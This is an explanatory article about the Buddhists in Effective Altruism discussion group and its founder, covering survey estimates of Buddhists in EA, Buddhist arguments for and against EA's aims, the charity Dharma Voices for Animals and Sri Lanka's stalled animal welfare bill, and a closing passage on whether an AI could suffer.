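# Buddhists in Effective Altruism: the online group and its case for linking Buddhist practice with EA causes

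## What is Buddhists in Effective Altruism, and how large is it?

Buddhists in Effective Altruism (Buddhists in EA) is an online discussion group for people who practise Buddhism and take part in effective altruism. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about AI safety and Buddhism, started it on Facebook in 2019 and relaunched it as an email list in February 2026. Only members can read its discussions. The public writing on Buddhism and effective altruism comes from individuals who post under their own names, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and who may not belong to the group.

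Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then try to do it. They compare broad problems, called cause areas, before deciding where to give money or spend a career. In *Buddhism and effective altruism*, the philosopher Baker lists improving global health, ending factory farming and safeguarding humanity's long-term future among the movement's core efforts. Work on the risks of AI usually falls under the long-term future. Effective altruists also aim to be impartial, giving a stranger's suffering on another continent as much weight as a neighbour's.

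The Dharma, the Buddha's teachings and the practice that follows from them, starts from dukkha. Baker, who uses the Sanskrit spelling duhkha, defines it as "unsatisfactoriness, dis-ease, suffering". The word covers both acute pain and the milder sense that nothing quite satisfies. Samsara is the cycle of death and rebirth that continues until a being reaches enlightenment. Baker explains that Buddhists consider samsara undesirable because dukkha outweighs well-being in unenlightened life.

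In Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that includes Zen and the Tibetan schools, practitioners may take the bodhisattva vow, a promise to seek awakening for everyone's sake. A short version appears in Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025), an article about a separate Buddhist project on AI: "For the sake of all sentient life, I shall achieve awakening." Metta, or loving-kindness, is both an attitude and a meditation. The meditator typically begins with goodwill towards herself or someone close, then extends it to strangers, to people she finds difficult and finally to all beings. Both the vow and metta aim to include all beings, which is their most obvious similarity to EA's impartiality.

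### From a conference meetup to a mailing list

At the EA Global San Francisco 2019 conference, Steven Zhang led a "People of Faith" meetup where attendees discussed how their religious practice fitted with EA. Worley attended and learned about EA for Christians. He thought Buddhists could have something similar, so he set up a Facebook group and announced it on the EA Forum. He conceded that it was nowhere near as organised as the Christian group.

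Worley invited anyone interested in EA to join if they practised Buddhism or thought "Buddhist" was a reasonable label for themselves. When a reader asked whether he saw Buddhism as a value system, a world model, a beneficial practice, a community or something else, Worley answered that it was many things but at heart a way of life. He described the values and practices people usually list as "implementation details" of something harder to put into words. A group built on that view has little reason to test anyone's beliefs about doctrines such as rebirth.

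In the announcement, Worley also pointed readers to the Effective Meditation Meetup, a weekly gathering in Berkeley, California, that the Facebook group had not created. People met on Tuesdays at 8:30 pm at a venue called REACH, whose calendar also listed the meetup as "Rationalist Meditation". They sat for about half an hour and then talked about meditation until 9:30 or until everyone had gone home, whichever came later. It is the only regular in-person meeting Worley mentioned in either of his announcements.

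An undated EA Forum page describes an online group called EA for Buddhists, which may be the same group. The page mentions neither Worley nor Facebook. It describes the group as non-denominational and open to "all serious students of the Way" who consider themselves to be practising Buddhist teachings and who engage with EA. Worley used a similar phrase, "the Buddha way", in his 2019 reply, which makes a connection likely but not certain. This description is slightly narrower than the one on Facebook, since a person who merely finds the label reasonable might hesitate to call herself a serious student.

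Worley (2026), in *Relaunching Buddhists in EA*, announced on 11 February 2026 that the Facebook group would restart as a mailing list on Google Groups. He no longer used Facebook, believed many others had left it too, and spent most of his time in the group removing spam to protect members. He did not say how many people had belonged to the old group or how many he expected to move to the new one.

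### What the list is for, and who can read it

Worley moderates the list, as he did the Facebook group, and keeps it to the overlap between Buddhism and EA because people who want to discuss either subject alone have plenty of other places to do it. He has said he will allow marginal material if members are relaxed about it, so long as the list does not slide into discussing only EA or only Buddhism. The Google Groups description of Buddhists in EA adds a second purpose that the relaunch announcement leaves out, which is to coordinate "Buddhist-inspired EA activities", but it does not specify what those activities might be.

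Anyone can find and join the list, whereas people had to ask to join the Facebook group. New members can submit posts immediately, but a moderator must approve them before they appear, which is a sensible precaution for a group that had just moved to escape spam. The list is in English. As in the Facebook group, only members can see the conversations and other members' names.

An outsider therefore cannot tell how many people subscribe to the list, how often they write, whether the Facebook members moved to it, or whether it has led to any donations or projects. Outsiders also lack the evidence to say what members believe. The group is open to anyone and has one narrow rule about topics, so it could include strict Theravadins, secular meditators, and people who believe in neither karma nor rebirth.

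### The founder

Worley is easier to describe because he has published a lot. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI whose readership overlaps heavily with EA's, he introduces himself as the author of a book on why all knowledge of the truth is fundamentally uncertain, and says he has also written a lot about AI safety, personal development and Buddhism. His 2026 posts range from "How to Suffer Less" to "Endogenous Alignment". He signed earlier work G Gordon Worley III, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists him under that name as founder and research director of the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute. He hoped to use the institute to apply phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, to the dangers of advanced AI, but has since called it "currently-dormant". He has also written an essay that interprets EA through the paramitas, the "perfections" a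 bodhisattva cultivates.

Worley is a fairly critical participant in the movement. In EA Forum comments, he has said he is more willing than most effective altruists to judge a project by something other than its consequences. He thinks looking only at consequences can lead to errors that are easy to catch from a duty-based or virtue-based view. For example, he is wary of unconditional cash transfers because he finds most of the evidence for them too narrow to show what happens to a society that comes to depend on handouts. Worley associates these views with a current called integral altruism, or "int/a", and repeats an acquaintance's summary: "EA is fundamentally Protestant, int/a is fundamentally Buddhist."

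Elsewhere in the same comments, he tells effective altruists not to let the movement become their whole social world. He warns that people who have only a personal and a professional life, without a third part such as a religious life, risk losing everything at once if the two collide. He was discussing dating and shared houses rather than the Buddhist group, but the advice suggests that he values religious practice partly because it is separate from EA.

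### Estimating the numbers

Worley gives no membership figure in his announcements, and the Google Groups page shows none to outsiders. The best substitute is the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the movement that has included a question about religion in some years. It measures how many Buddhists are in EA rather than how many joined the group, but it gives some idea of how many potential members the group has.

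| Survey year | Respondents | Buddhist share | Number of Buddhists | Atheist, agnostic or non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,837 | 1.9% | about 35 at most | 80.6% |
| 2018 | 2,607 | 3.34% | 79 | 80% |
| 2019 | 2,513 | 5.4% | about 135 at most | about 86% |
| 2022 | 3,567 | no figure in the text | unknown | 79.81% |
| 2024 | 2,078 | no question on religion | unknown | unknown |

The respondent count for 2017 comes from Gertsch, in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, and the figure of 79 Buddhists comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*. The numbers of Buddhists for 2017 and 2019 are upper limits because they assume that every respondent answered the question on religion. In 2018, about nine in ten did.

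On these figures, the Buddhist share nearly tripled in two years. Neil Dullaghan, who wrote up the 2019 results for Rethink Charity, suggested that the rise might be related to a larger share of respondents who gave their race as Asian. His numbers only partly support this. Asian respondents made up 12% of the Buddhists in 2018 and 19% in 2019, so Asian Buddhists went from roughly 0.4% of the sample to 1%. That accounts for about three tenths of the increase in the Buddhist share between 2018 and 2019. The rest came from Buddhists of other backgrounds, who still made up about four in five Buddhist respondents in 2019.

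It is less certain whether the movement itself became more Buddhist. A rise from 3.34% to 5.4% would be too large to attribute to chance in random samples of this size, but people chose to take part, often because they followed EA media, and Dullaghan warned that nobody knows what the true EA population looks like. Another reason for caution is that the non-religious share fell from 87% in 2015 to about 80% in 2017, rose to 86% in 2019 and was back near 80% in 2022. Swings that large in so short a time are probably partly due to who answered and how the researchers counted.

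There is less data on religion after 2019. The organisers left the question out of the next survey to save space and restored it in 2022. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, reported no significant change in the non-religious majority since 2019, and their text doesn't single out any faith. They put that majority at 79.81%, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report's 86%, so the two reports may well have treated the answers differently. The 2024 survey omitted the question again. When a reader asked about it, the researchers said the results from 2019 to 2022 suggested relatively little change. That would put Buddhists at something like one respondent in twenty, but the last firm percentage is now seven years old.

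Moss's *EA Survey 2019 Series* estimated that the EA movement had 5,000 to 10,000 people worldwide. If the 2018 and 2019 shares of Buddhists held across the whole movement, it would have had about 170 to 540 Buddhists when Worley opened the Facebook group. The true figure could fall outside this range if Buddhists were more or less likely than others to fill in the survey.

EA for Christians offers another way to guess the group's size. Bauman (2019), in *An update on the make-up of the EA for Christians community*, counted 570 members in its Facebook group at the end of that year, while the 2018 EA Survey had found 209 Christians. If Buddhists had joined their own group in the same proportion, it would have had a little over 200 members. That is probably too high for 2019, because the Buddhist group was new and, according to its founder, much less organised. Facebook membership is also a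 weak sign of commitment. Only 59% of the 156 people who answered Bauman's questionnaire called themselves effective altruists.

The response to Worley's posts gives a rough sense of the group's reach. EA Forum readers vote posts up or down, and the relaunch announcement had 15 points and no comments, which was ordinary for the week. Of the 50 posts in the forum's listing for 6 to 11 February 2026, 22 had more points, 26 had fewer, and half had no comments. The most popular had 166 points. The lack of comments is also weak evidence of low interest, because the post invited readers to join a mailing list and an interested reader would simply sign up. The 2019 announcement had drawn seven comments, three of them about a link that one reader could not open.

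Worley's other Buddhist posts have also drawn little response on the forum. As of May 2025, "EA and the Paramitas", published in January 2020, had 8 points and no comments. A December 2021 invitation to an all-night meditation on Bodhi Day, the festival of the Buddha's enlightenment, had 6 points and one comment. Worley's writing on other subjects has sometimes scored much higher. "Illegible impact is still impact", which he posted a month after the paramitas essay, reached 135 points.

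When volunteers launched EA for Jews after a March 2021 proposal, they cited Buddhists in EA and EA for Christians as evidence that faith-based groups can succeed at outreach and community-building. They gave no figures for either group.

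## Does Buddhist ethics support the aims of effective altruism?

Worley wrote a series of posts in July 2019 to help get the Facebook group started, about how the six paramitas, or perfections, relate to EA. He was reading *Deep Hope*, a book on the perfections by his former teacher, and wrote a post as he finished each chapter. He described the posts as low-effort and acknowledged that Buddhists in other lineages might read the teachings differently. He later republished them on the EA Forum, so they are among the few pieces of the group's writing that outsiders can read.

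### Six perfections and four vows

The easiest perfection to connect to EA is dana, or giving, often translated as "charity". Worley points out that dana includes receiving. Effective altruists do discuss looking after themselves, but he thinks they often do so apologetically, as a way to give more later. Shila means virtue or skilful action, and Worley suggests "effectiveness" as a looser translation. He argues that people often can't foresee the effects of their actions, so they should also rely on the ethical precepts they have vowed to keep and on skill gained through experience. He thinks effective altruists' habit of optimising can leave out important things, and asks them to consider whether they might do so much good in one respect that they make things worse in others.

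Worley sees kshanti, or patience, in EA's research and scepticism. Effective altruists think a problem through before acting, though they can also delay needlessly by thinking too long. Virya, or wholehearted effort, means getting on with the work. Worley also uses it to criticise obsession with personal efficiency, since trying to do more than one can may be a self-centred attachment. He admits that the link to dhyana, or meditation, is a stretch, and suggests treating altruistic work itself as meditation. Prajna, or wisdom, means seeing the world as it is, which anyone who wants to be effective needs to do. Worley takes it to include constant doubt about whether one is doing the most good.

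Linking the six perfections to EA is more useful as advice to someone already in EA than as a reason to join. A Buddhist who gave every spare hour to a local hospice could practise all six without asking whether those hours would help more people elsewhere, and asking that question distinguishes EA from most other charity.

Buddhist ethics and EA agree more closely on impartiality. In *Doing good better*, Pieters likens EA's equal concern for everyone to the Buddhist virtue of equanimity, which extends to strangers, animals and enemies. He also compares EA's interest in future generations with karma, because Buddhists hold that the consequences of intentional acts continue indefinitely. The main difference he sees is that effective altruists mostly treat external causes of suffering, such as poverty, while Buddhists treat mental ones, such as greed and hatred. He considers the two complementary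 because EA can deal with the most urgent material problems and Buddhist practice with the suffering that remains. Baker notes in *Buddhism and effective altruism* that the Tibetan Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard found "no fundamental difference" between his own view of altruism and that of Peter Singer, one of EA's leading philosophers.

A more combative EA Forum post argues that the Buddha was an effective altruist. Its author cites four bodhisattva vows, which in their simplest form are to save all people, renounce all worldly desires, learn all teachings and attain perfect enlightenment. The vow to save everyone comes first, and the author argues that nobody can renounce all worldly desires before fulfilling it, because the wish to save everyone is itself a worldly desire. The author concludes that Buddhists who only meditate have neglected their first vow.

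The author then borrows Singer's best-known argument, that someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, at the cost of a pair of shoes, should also give up a similar sum to save a child overseas. The author argues that no Buddhist would leave the child in the pond for fear of "giving in to attachment", so none should ignore the distant child either. The author also wants outreach to the world's Buddhists, who number 300 million according to the post, and an "Effective Buddhist Monastery" that would host a charity incubator.

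The order of the vows is weak evidence, since nothing in the wording requires anyone to finish one before starting the next. A bigger difficulty is the meaning of "save", because the longer versions that the author also quotes speak of freeing or liberating beings, and pulling a child from a pond does not liberate her in the Buddhist sense. Commenters had more practical doubts. One, who had attended a secular Buddhist group for a couple of years, thought such a group would reject a demand to do the maximum and suggested "efficient altruism" instead. Another thought some people should practise and teach full time to keep the tradition alive. A third offered to donate to the monastery and move in. *Reflections on the Buddhist and the Ethicist*, a post about Singer's dialogue with the Buddhist nun Shih Chao-Hwei, expresses doubt that the Buddha would have been an effective altruist.

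### Agreement on principles

Baker's chapter is a more careful test because he separates EA's principles from its causes and asks what Indian Buddhist philosophers of roughly the first to eighth centuries would have thought of each. He expects them to agree that people have strong reasons to help others, and notes that the ideal bodhisattva goes further than EA by devoting herself entirely to helping. He also thinks they would mostly accept that anyone trying to help should do as much good as possible, whoever benefits. Śāntideva, an eighth-century monk whose work is perhaps the most important source for Mahayana ethics, tells bodhisattvas to "abandon a small benefit in order to accomplish a greater benefit".

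The first disagreement is about moral uncertainty. Effective altruists try to stay open to several ethical theories in case the one they favour is wrong. The Buddhists Baker describes would study which methods work best but would not reconsider the final goal, which they believe the Buddha settled. They would attribute anyone's doubts about that goal to delusion.

Scholars also dispute whether Śāntideva judged acts by their consequences. He wrote religious verse to inspire people to become bodhisattvas, and some interpreters think he cared more about cultivating virtue or changing how people see the world. Baker doubts that the texts settle the matter, but he points to one clue against the consequentialist reading. On some traditional accounts, samsara contains infinitely many beings, so no finite amount of help changes the total amount of good or bad. This is a serious problem for someone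 who wants to maximise the total, but bodhisattvas vow to save "numberless" beings and seem untroubled by it.

### The samsaric futility problem

Baker's main objection arises when someone applies these fairly similar principles in a world where rebirth is real. He calls it the samsaric futility problem. The argument runs as follows:

1. Beings who die without awakening go on to another life in samsara.
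2. Across unenlightened existence as a whole, dukkha outweighs well-being.
3. Only awakening ends this for good, because it removes the delusion that causes dukkha.
4. Saving lives, ending factory farming and preventing extinction do not in themselves bring anyone closer to awakening.
5. Those efforts therefore leave beings with the same basic problem, and in the long run they are ineffective.

The delusion in the third premise is the belief that each person is a lasting self. Buddhists hold that a person is a series of connected physical and mental events. Someone who feels like a self craves what seems good for that self and resists what seems bad, and this craving and aversion produce dukkha.

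Suppose a bed net saves a three-year-old girl from malaria and she lives to seventy. If rebirth is real, the net delays her next life by 67 years. Baker accepts that this is a benefit, since some positions in samsara are better than others. But the girl may have countless lives ahead of her, some of them in hell realms, and the net does not reduce the number of those lives. Turning Earth into a utopia would have the same limitation, because its inhabitants would eventually die and be reborn elsewhere.

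The fourth premise is the easiest to question in her case. Buddhists traditionally regard a human birth as the best for seeking awakening, because humans suffer enough to want a way out but not so much that they cannot practise. The net gives the girl 67 more years of that opportunity. The value of those years depends on whether she encounters the Dharma, which is unlikely in the African countries where most malaria deaths occur. Extinction would free nobody, since everyone would be reborn elsewhere, but Baker similarly allows that Buddhists might want to prevent it if Earth offered unusually good conditions for practice.

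One of the Jataka tales, stories of the Buddha's earlier lives, seems to be a counterexample. In it, he offers his body to a starving tigress who is about to eat her cubs. This does nothing obvious for the tigress's awakening. Baker replies that such acts train the giver in compassion, which a bodhisattva needs in order to teach others effectively.

Baker thinks a bodhisattva in training is unlikely to join EA, even just to do her worldly good efficiently, because the Buddhist tradition warns that people who have not dealt with their own delusion will misjudge the effects of their help, especially distant effects. The claim that ending one's own suffering comes before AI safety rests on a similar idea. He expects Buddhists to distrust both GiveWell, which estimates how many lives charities save per dollar, and arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The warning seems weaker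 against GiveWell, since researchers can at least count bed nets and deaths.

Baker suggests that Buddhists who accept the futility argument fund monasteries, new practice centres, and research into which kinds of meditation most reliably lead to awakening. A donor who enables two other people to become bodhisattvas would do more good than if she became one herself. Baker is less keen on Buddhists working to reduce poverty, partly because others already spend billions on it. Effective altruists use much the same reasoning to favour neglected causes, so his objection challenges EA's choice of causes far more than its method.

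### If there is no rebirth

Many contemporary Buddhists doubt or reject rebirth, so they drop the first premise. Without rebirth, the girl's death at three would have been the end of her, and the net gives her 67 of the 70 years she will ever have. No later lives make that benefit look small, so the futility argument fails.

The second premise, that dukkha outweighs well-being in every unawakened life, also implies that the net has given the girl 67 years that are bad for her on balance. The philosopher Jan Westerhoff objects that, without rebirth, death alone would end suffering, which is the goal of Buddhist practice, and he treats this as a reason to accept rebirth. Love of All Wisdom's *Beyond the removal of suffering* (2017), whose author rejects rebirth, argues instead that Westerhoff has exposed a deeper problem with some core Buddhist teachings as usually understood, since freedom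 from sorrow would also mean freedom from joy.

In *Is Buddhism without rebirth 'nihilism with a happy face'?*, Baker accepts that dukkha pervades unawakened life but denies that it makes every such life bad. He imagines someone walking beside a lake who sees sunlight break through the clouds and feels grateful to be alive. The experience contains dukkha, because the moment will pass and part of the walker may want the colours to be brighter. But the experience is still good overall, just as a literary masterpiece with one typo is still good. If single experiences can be good on balance, a whole life can be too, in the right conditions.

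Baker concedes that, by Buddhist standards, total human welfare so far may well be negative. This leaves a gap in the case for bed nets, because he has shown that the girl's extra years could be good for her but not that they probably will be. A secular Buddhist who donates to a malaria charity also has to judge that ordinary lives, including those of poor people, are usually worth living. Most people would readily agree, but not on the basis of the Buddha's teaching about dukkha.

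Some effective altruists also doubt that happiness can make up for suffering. Baker rejects the view that nothing is positively good, because it implies that a world without sentient life would be the best one. An EA Forum reader replied that the alternative is just as horrifying, because it implies that some beings' bliss, if great enough, could outweigh the torture of others. Baker's editor answered that, on the reader's view, it would be wrong to create a blissful world if one inhabitant would stub a toe.

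Baker thinks Buddhists and effective altruists can learn from each other whether or not rebirth happens. Traditional Buddhists did not explicitly ask how to help the most beings with limited resources, and he recommends that Buddhists today start asking. Effective altruists tend to assume that different theories of well-being recommend much the same actions. That assumption is wrong if the Buddhist account of dukkha is right, and someone who rejects rebirth can still accept that account.

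Baker also wants effective altruists to argue for their secular view of the universe instead of assuming it. He argues that money is better spent on monasteries than on bed nets if Buddhism is true, and that the reverse holds if the secular view is true. He thinks people should consider the question seriously before doing anything irreversible, such as committing large resources to settling other star systems. But he gives no probability for rebirth, so his argument offers little guidance on how much money, if any, a donor should move from nets to monasteries.

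### How dukkha differs from suffering

Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much they add to total well-being, usually count pain as bad in itself. Baker reads Buddhists as distinguishing an unpleasant sensation from the aversion a person may feel towards it, and holding that only the aversion makes her worse off. For example, a runner who enjoys pushing herself feels her muscles burn without suffering from it, and a blood test that fascinates one patient distresses another.

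The milder forms of dukkha are dissatisfaction when good things change or end, and the background unease of depending on causes that nobody controls. The girl with malaria would count as suffering on both the utilitarian and Buddhist views, because a feverish child is averse to her symptoms. Once she recovers, a utilitarian may see a healthy, happy child, while a Buddhist sees someone who still craves things that will not last. Utilitarians could adopt the Buddhist account, since utilitarianism does not require any particular view of well-being.

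In *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Baker (2025) argues that Theravada Buddhists can plausibly rank even a brief moment of full awakening above any amount of any other good. No number of healthy years would then be worth as much, which could upset the calculations that effective altruists rely on. Baker presents this ranking as his own extension of Theravada ethics, because he knows of no traditional source that discusses such trade-offs.

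Baker's ranking helps with the Repugnant Conclusion, a puzzle in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. One argument for it starts with the excellent lives, lowers their quality very slightly and greatly increases their number. This seems an improvement, and repeating it enough times leads to lives barely worth living. A Theravada Buddhist can reject the step at which people lose full awakening, because that loss is not slight. But this reply does not help below full awakening, where a vast number of barely good lives could still be better than any number of very good unawakened ones.

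A Buddhist practitioner commenting on Baker's work on the EA Forum suggested that rebirth changes population ethics more radically. In the traditional picture, as the commenter describes it, a finite set of beings moves through samsara. Their number falls when beings reach liberation but never rises, because Buddhists deny a first cause. A birth therefore brings an existing being into a new life rather than adding a being to the universe.

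If the stock contains *N* beings, total welfare is *N* times average welfare, so utilitarians who want the highest total and those who want the highest average would rank outcomes identically, at least until beings started to leave through awakening. The commenter argues that the share of beings who get a "fortunate human birth", with its chance of liberation, matters instead. Ordinary people can do little about this share beyond encouraging one another's altruism.

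This picture might give Buddhists a reason, which Baker does not consider, to want a large human population. He thinks they would find it alien to create new beings so that those beings could overcome suffering. But on the commenter's view, parents only allow existing beings to be born human when they might otherwise be animals or in hell. The argument depends on there being a finite number of beings, which contradicts the traditional accounts in which there are infinitely many.

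### Engaged Buddhism and effective altruism

The Engaged Buddhism movement applies Buddhist values to the social, political and environmental causes of suffering, so it is a more natural partner for EA than monasteries are. Baker's examples include environmental activism in Thailand, work against hunger in Sri Lanka, hospice care and attempts at peacemaking in Myanmar. Engaged Buddhists generally want to change the institutions and systems that cause suffering, but these reforms also face the futility problem if rebirth is real.

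Baker sees the biggest contrast in measurement. Engaged Buddhists have not tried to work out systematically which activities do the most good for the money or time spent. They tend to respond to visible social problems, whereas effective altruists' research also leads them to address dangers that have not yet materialised, such as engineered pandemics. A Zen practitioner writing in Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, defends the more immediate approach, preferring "skillful means", or judging what a situation calls for, to cold calculation. The writer would rather pay for bed nets than rely on anyone's ability to predict the distant future. Early effective altruists chose bed nets by calculating which charities could save a life for the least money, so the writer's disagreement is with long-range forecasts more than with measurement.

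The two movements also differ in motive. One EA Forum commenter complained that the Engaged Buddhists they knew would rather volunteer in person, even ineffectively, than "earn to give" (take a well-paid job and donate much of the salary). The commenter thought Engaged Buddhists cared more about satisfying a desire to help than about doing the most good. They also called Engaged Buddhism a movement of Western liberals, though Baker's Asian examples count against this.

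However, Buddhists have a reason to volunteer in person. Baker reads the early texts as recommending compassion mainly because cultivating it is part of a person's own path to liberation. On that view, volunteering matters partly for its effect on the volunteer, and an afternoon in a hospice may do more for her practice than a donation that helps more people. Choosing the hospice leaves the people the donation would have helped worse off, and an effective altruist would give their loss much more weight.

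Members of Treeleaf, an online Zen community, disagreed about the same trade-off in 2024. Ajo822 said in *Thoughts on Effective Altruism?* that EA's questions about scale, neglect and bottlenecks had helped with decisions about charity. Treeleaf's founder, the priest Jundo, supported helping people effectively, but asked what would happen to charities that lost their donors. Another member replied that small, inefficient projects can still serve the people around them, and that many Zen centres would fail an EA analysis.

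## What follows for animals and digital minds?

Buddhists have always counted animals as sentient, meaning able to feel. Traditional Buddhists have an extra reason to care about animals, because they believe a wasp or a cow may have been human in an earlier life and may be human again. Tibetan teachers often ask students to consider that every being has been their mother. Buddhists who reject rebirth can't use that argument, but they can still use one from Śāntideva. He argues that if no lasting self owns a pain, I have no special reason to prevent a pain because it is "mine". People should therefore prevent either everyone's suffering or nobody's, and since they all try to prevent their own, they should prevent everyone's.

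Singer reaches a similar conclusion without the doctrine of no-self, by basing an animal's moral claim on its capacity to suffer. Neither argument establishes which beings can suffer. Most people would say that a pig can, fewer that a prawn can, and fewer still that a computer program can.

### Learning to care about insects

*The Buddhist and the Ethicist* is a book of conversations between Singer and Shih Chao-Hwei, who is from Taiwan. Singer asks her how Buddhist teaching can move people to help strangers they feel no connection to. She answers that people who try to extend their affection for family and friends to others will eventually reach a limit. In her view, a bodhisattva instead works on her self-concern, so that the love she would normally keep for herself and those close to her becomes concern for anyone who needs help.

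People can practise this through metta meditation, which extends goodwill in stages. In *Reflections on the Buddhist and the Ethicist*, an essayist who once lived at a Tibetan Buddhist meditation centre reports that the practice helped them "begin to sense the possibility of feeling empathy" for insects and future digital minds.

There is little reason to doubt that the essayist warmed to insects and digital minds, but this is weak evidence that metta caused the change. Effective altruists talk about both far more than most people do, so the essayist might have warmed to them anyway. Other meditators might not respond in the same way, and those who did might not act differently. A better test would randomly assign people to several weeks of metta or some other calming exercise, then compare how much each group gave to an insect welfare charity months later. Even if the metta group gave more,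 that would not show that insects suffer, because people can also feel tenderness towards things that cannot suffer, such as teddy bears.

The essayist has also met Buddhists who took the bodhisattva vow and concluded that they could best improve the world by spending most of their lives alone on retreat. People can evidently sympathize with all beings and still disagree a lot about how to help them.

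Singer and Chao-Hwei seem to misunderstand each other when they discuss moral obligation. He asks what a Buddhist would say to someone who doesn't care about people in need, and she thinks he is asking how to persuade that person. The essayist suspects that Buddhists lack a strong concept of obligation, and recalls a Tibetan lama who advised replacing "should" with "would like". On this reading, metta mainly supplies motivation. It could help an effective altruist who already believes that insects matter but feels nothing for them, though it would give a sceptic about insect pain no new reason to change her mind.

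### Dharma Voices for Animals

Dharma Voices for Animals (DVA) is the clearest example of Buddhist advocacy funded by EA money. It is a US-based charity, separate from Buddhists in EA, that campaigns among Buddhists, mostly in Sri Lanka, Thailand, Vietnam and the United States. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to EA that is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended grants to DVA of $150,000 in July 2020 and $101,000 in August 2022. Both grants ran for two years and supported work on farm animal welfare legislation in Sri Lanka.

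Dharma Voices for Animals appeals to Sri Lankans on explicitly religious grounds. In its *Sri Lanka Animal Welfare Bill Press Release* (2024), the group's operations director, Andrea Diaz, says that Buddhists "take vows to protect all living beings" and that a mostly Buddhist country is failing to give animals basic protection.

Animal Charity Evaluators (2021), which compares animal charities much as GiveWell compares health ones, recommended DVA largely because it worked with Buddhist communities where animal advocacy was new and small. Of the roughly 724 farmed animal organisations Animal Charity Evaluators knew of, 220 were in the United States, three in Vietnam, two in Thailand and one in Sri Lanka. Its *Announcing our 2021 charity recommendations* (2021) lists DVA as a Standout Charity, the tier below Top Charity. Animal Charity Evaluators had already given DVA grants in April 2019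 and June 2021.

The evaluators thought DVA's legislative work was particularly effective but admitted that there was little evidence for this. The index they used to compare countries also left out Sri Lanka. They estimated that about half of DVA's programme spending went towards outcomes, countries and species they considered a high priority. They were less keen on its veterinary care for companion animals, though they believed DVA used this work to get to know monks and nuns at temples. DVA also depended on very few donors. In 2020, at most four donations, each worth more than a fifth of its annual revenue, provided 86% of its funding.

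Animal Charity Evaluators' later review, *Dharma Voices for Animals* (2023), is more mixed. The evaluators no longer recommended the charity because they thought extra money would do slightly more good at other charities. But they judged its Sri Lankan campaign especially cost-effective because its potential impact on animals was so high, though that impact depended on a law that Parliament had not passed.

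### Twenty years of an animal welfare bill

Sri Lanka's main law against animal cruelty dates from 1907. According to Kavishka, in *A 'Duty of Care' to Animals*, it protects only domestic and captive animals, and the maximum fine is 100 rupees, which Dharma Voices for Animals puts at 33 cents. In 2000, the lawyer Senaka Weeraratna began work for the country's Law Commission on a replacement law, and the commission sent a finished bill to the president in 2006. A Buddhist monk who sat in Parliament introduced the bill in 2010, but it lapsed when that Parliament ended.

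Eighteen animal welfare groups and activists later took the matter to the Court of Appeal, which in January 2019 told the authorities to speed up the bill. In their petition *Take action to enact Sri Lanka's animal welfare bill without further delay*, campaigners for the bill thank DVA for moral support in that case. A revised bill had its first reading in Parliament in March 2022 and advanced to the second, but Parliament never passed it.

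DVA has backed the bill since 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Dharma Voices for Animals* (2022) credits the group with helping to secure commitments from a majority of members of Parliament, and by July 2024, 140 members had declared their support on video. The bill still stalled, and a general election that November replaced many of these members. DVA blamed fellow animal rights campaigners as well as politicians. Its undated *Animal Welfare Bill Update* accuses the campaigners of holding up an agreed bill because of an "all or nothing" mentality.

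The government published a new version of the bill in July 2026. The Morning reported that it followed recommendations from an expert committee set up under a Cabinet decision in December 2025. The new bill covers every living being other than humans, makes a duty of care towards animals one of the law's aims, and raises the maximum fine for cruelty to a pregnant animal to 500,000 rupees.

Kavishka calls the bill a substantial improvement on the current law but regrets what drafters have removed since 2006. The original plan was for a national authority that could prosecute, but the new bill provides only a committee to advise the minister. The bill also leaves slaughter to older legislation, including the Butchers' Ordinance of 1893, which Weeraratna (2026), in *Animal Welfare Bill 2026*, calls "totally unacceptable". Daily FT's *Animal Welfare Bill* (2026), by contrast, objects that the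 definition of an animal is far too broad because it includes fish, prawns and crabs. Many Buddhists and effective altruists would consider that breadth one of the bill's best features.

Buddhist tradition has also made reform harder. Temples use elephants in ceremonial processions, and Kavishka describes fieldwork at one festival in 2023 where handlers kept visibly agitated elephants in chains. The bill does not regulate this practice, and he thinks an exemption for restraining elephants in public places may protect it. The 2006 draft also included a ban on slaughtering buffaloes. Critics associate such bans with Sinhala-Buddhist majority politics, and the bans disproportionately affect Muslims, who are heavily involved in the meat industry. A campaign that appeals to Buddhist identity could unintentionally aggravate that conflict.

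Parliament does not appear to have passed the bill by the end of August 2026. Ada Derana's *New Animal Welfare Bill seeks stronger legal protection for animals* (2026) reported on 17 August that a former head of the national zoo department was still urging members to vote for it. On 30 August, Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka's Animal Welfare Law Caught Between Culture, Politics and Compassion* (2026) described the bill as delayed. Parliament passed a separate amendment to the 1958 Animals Act more quickly, sixteen days after its first reading, according to Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Speaker Endorses Two Bills Passed in Parliament* (2026).

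Six years after Open Philanthropy's first grant, DVA's work had still not led to a new law. The grants may still have been worthwhile, since even a small chance of protecting a whole country's farmed animals could justify $251,000. If the bill passed, it would be hard to tell how much credit DVA deserved, because other people drafted it and won the court order, and Kavishka's history of the bill does not mention DVA. A Buddhist who accepts the samsaric futility problem would add that even an excellent law leaves the animals in samsara.

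### Could an AI suffer?

People don't need a theory of mind to see that a chained elephant can suffer. Judging whether an AI can suffer depends much more on such a theory, and Buddhists disagree about what theirs implies.

Some appeal to the doctrine of no-self. When a Zen priest announced plans to ordain an AI system as a novice, critics objected that an AI is just a process, a stream of causes and effects without a soul. The priest agreed but replied that Buddhism teaches the same about humans. The priest left open whether an AI will ever appear to itself as a self.

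This is a good reply to that objection, because if lacking a lasting self excluded an AI from moral concern, it would exclude everyone else too. But the reply gives no reason to believe that an AI feels anything, since a river is also a stream of causes and effects without a self. Buddhists traditionally divide a person into five aggregates: body, feeling, perception, mental formations such as intentions, and consciousness. They deny that a person has a self beyond these five, but they accept that she has feelings. Anyone who argues that an AI is in the same position has to show that its processes include feeling.

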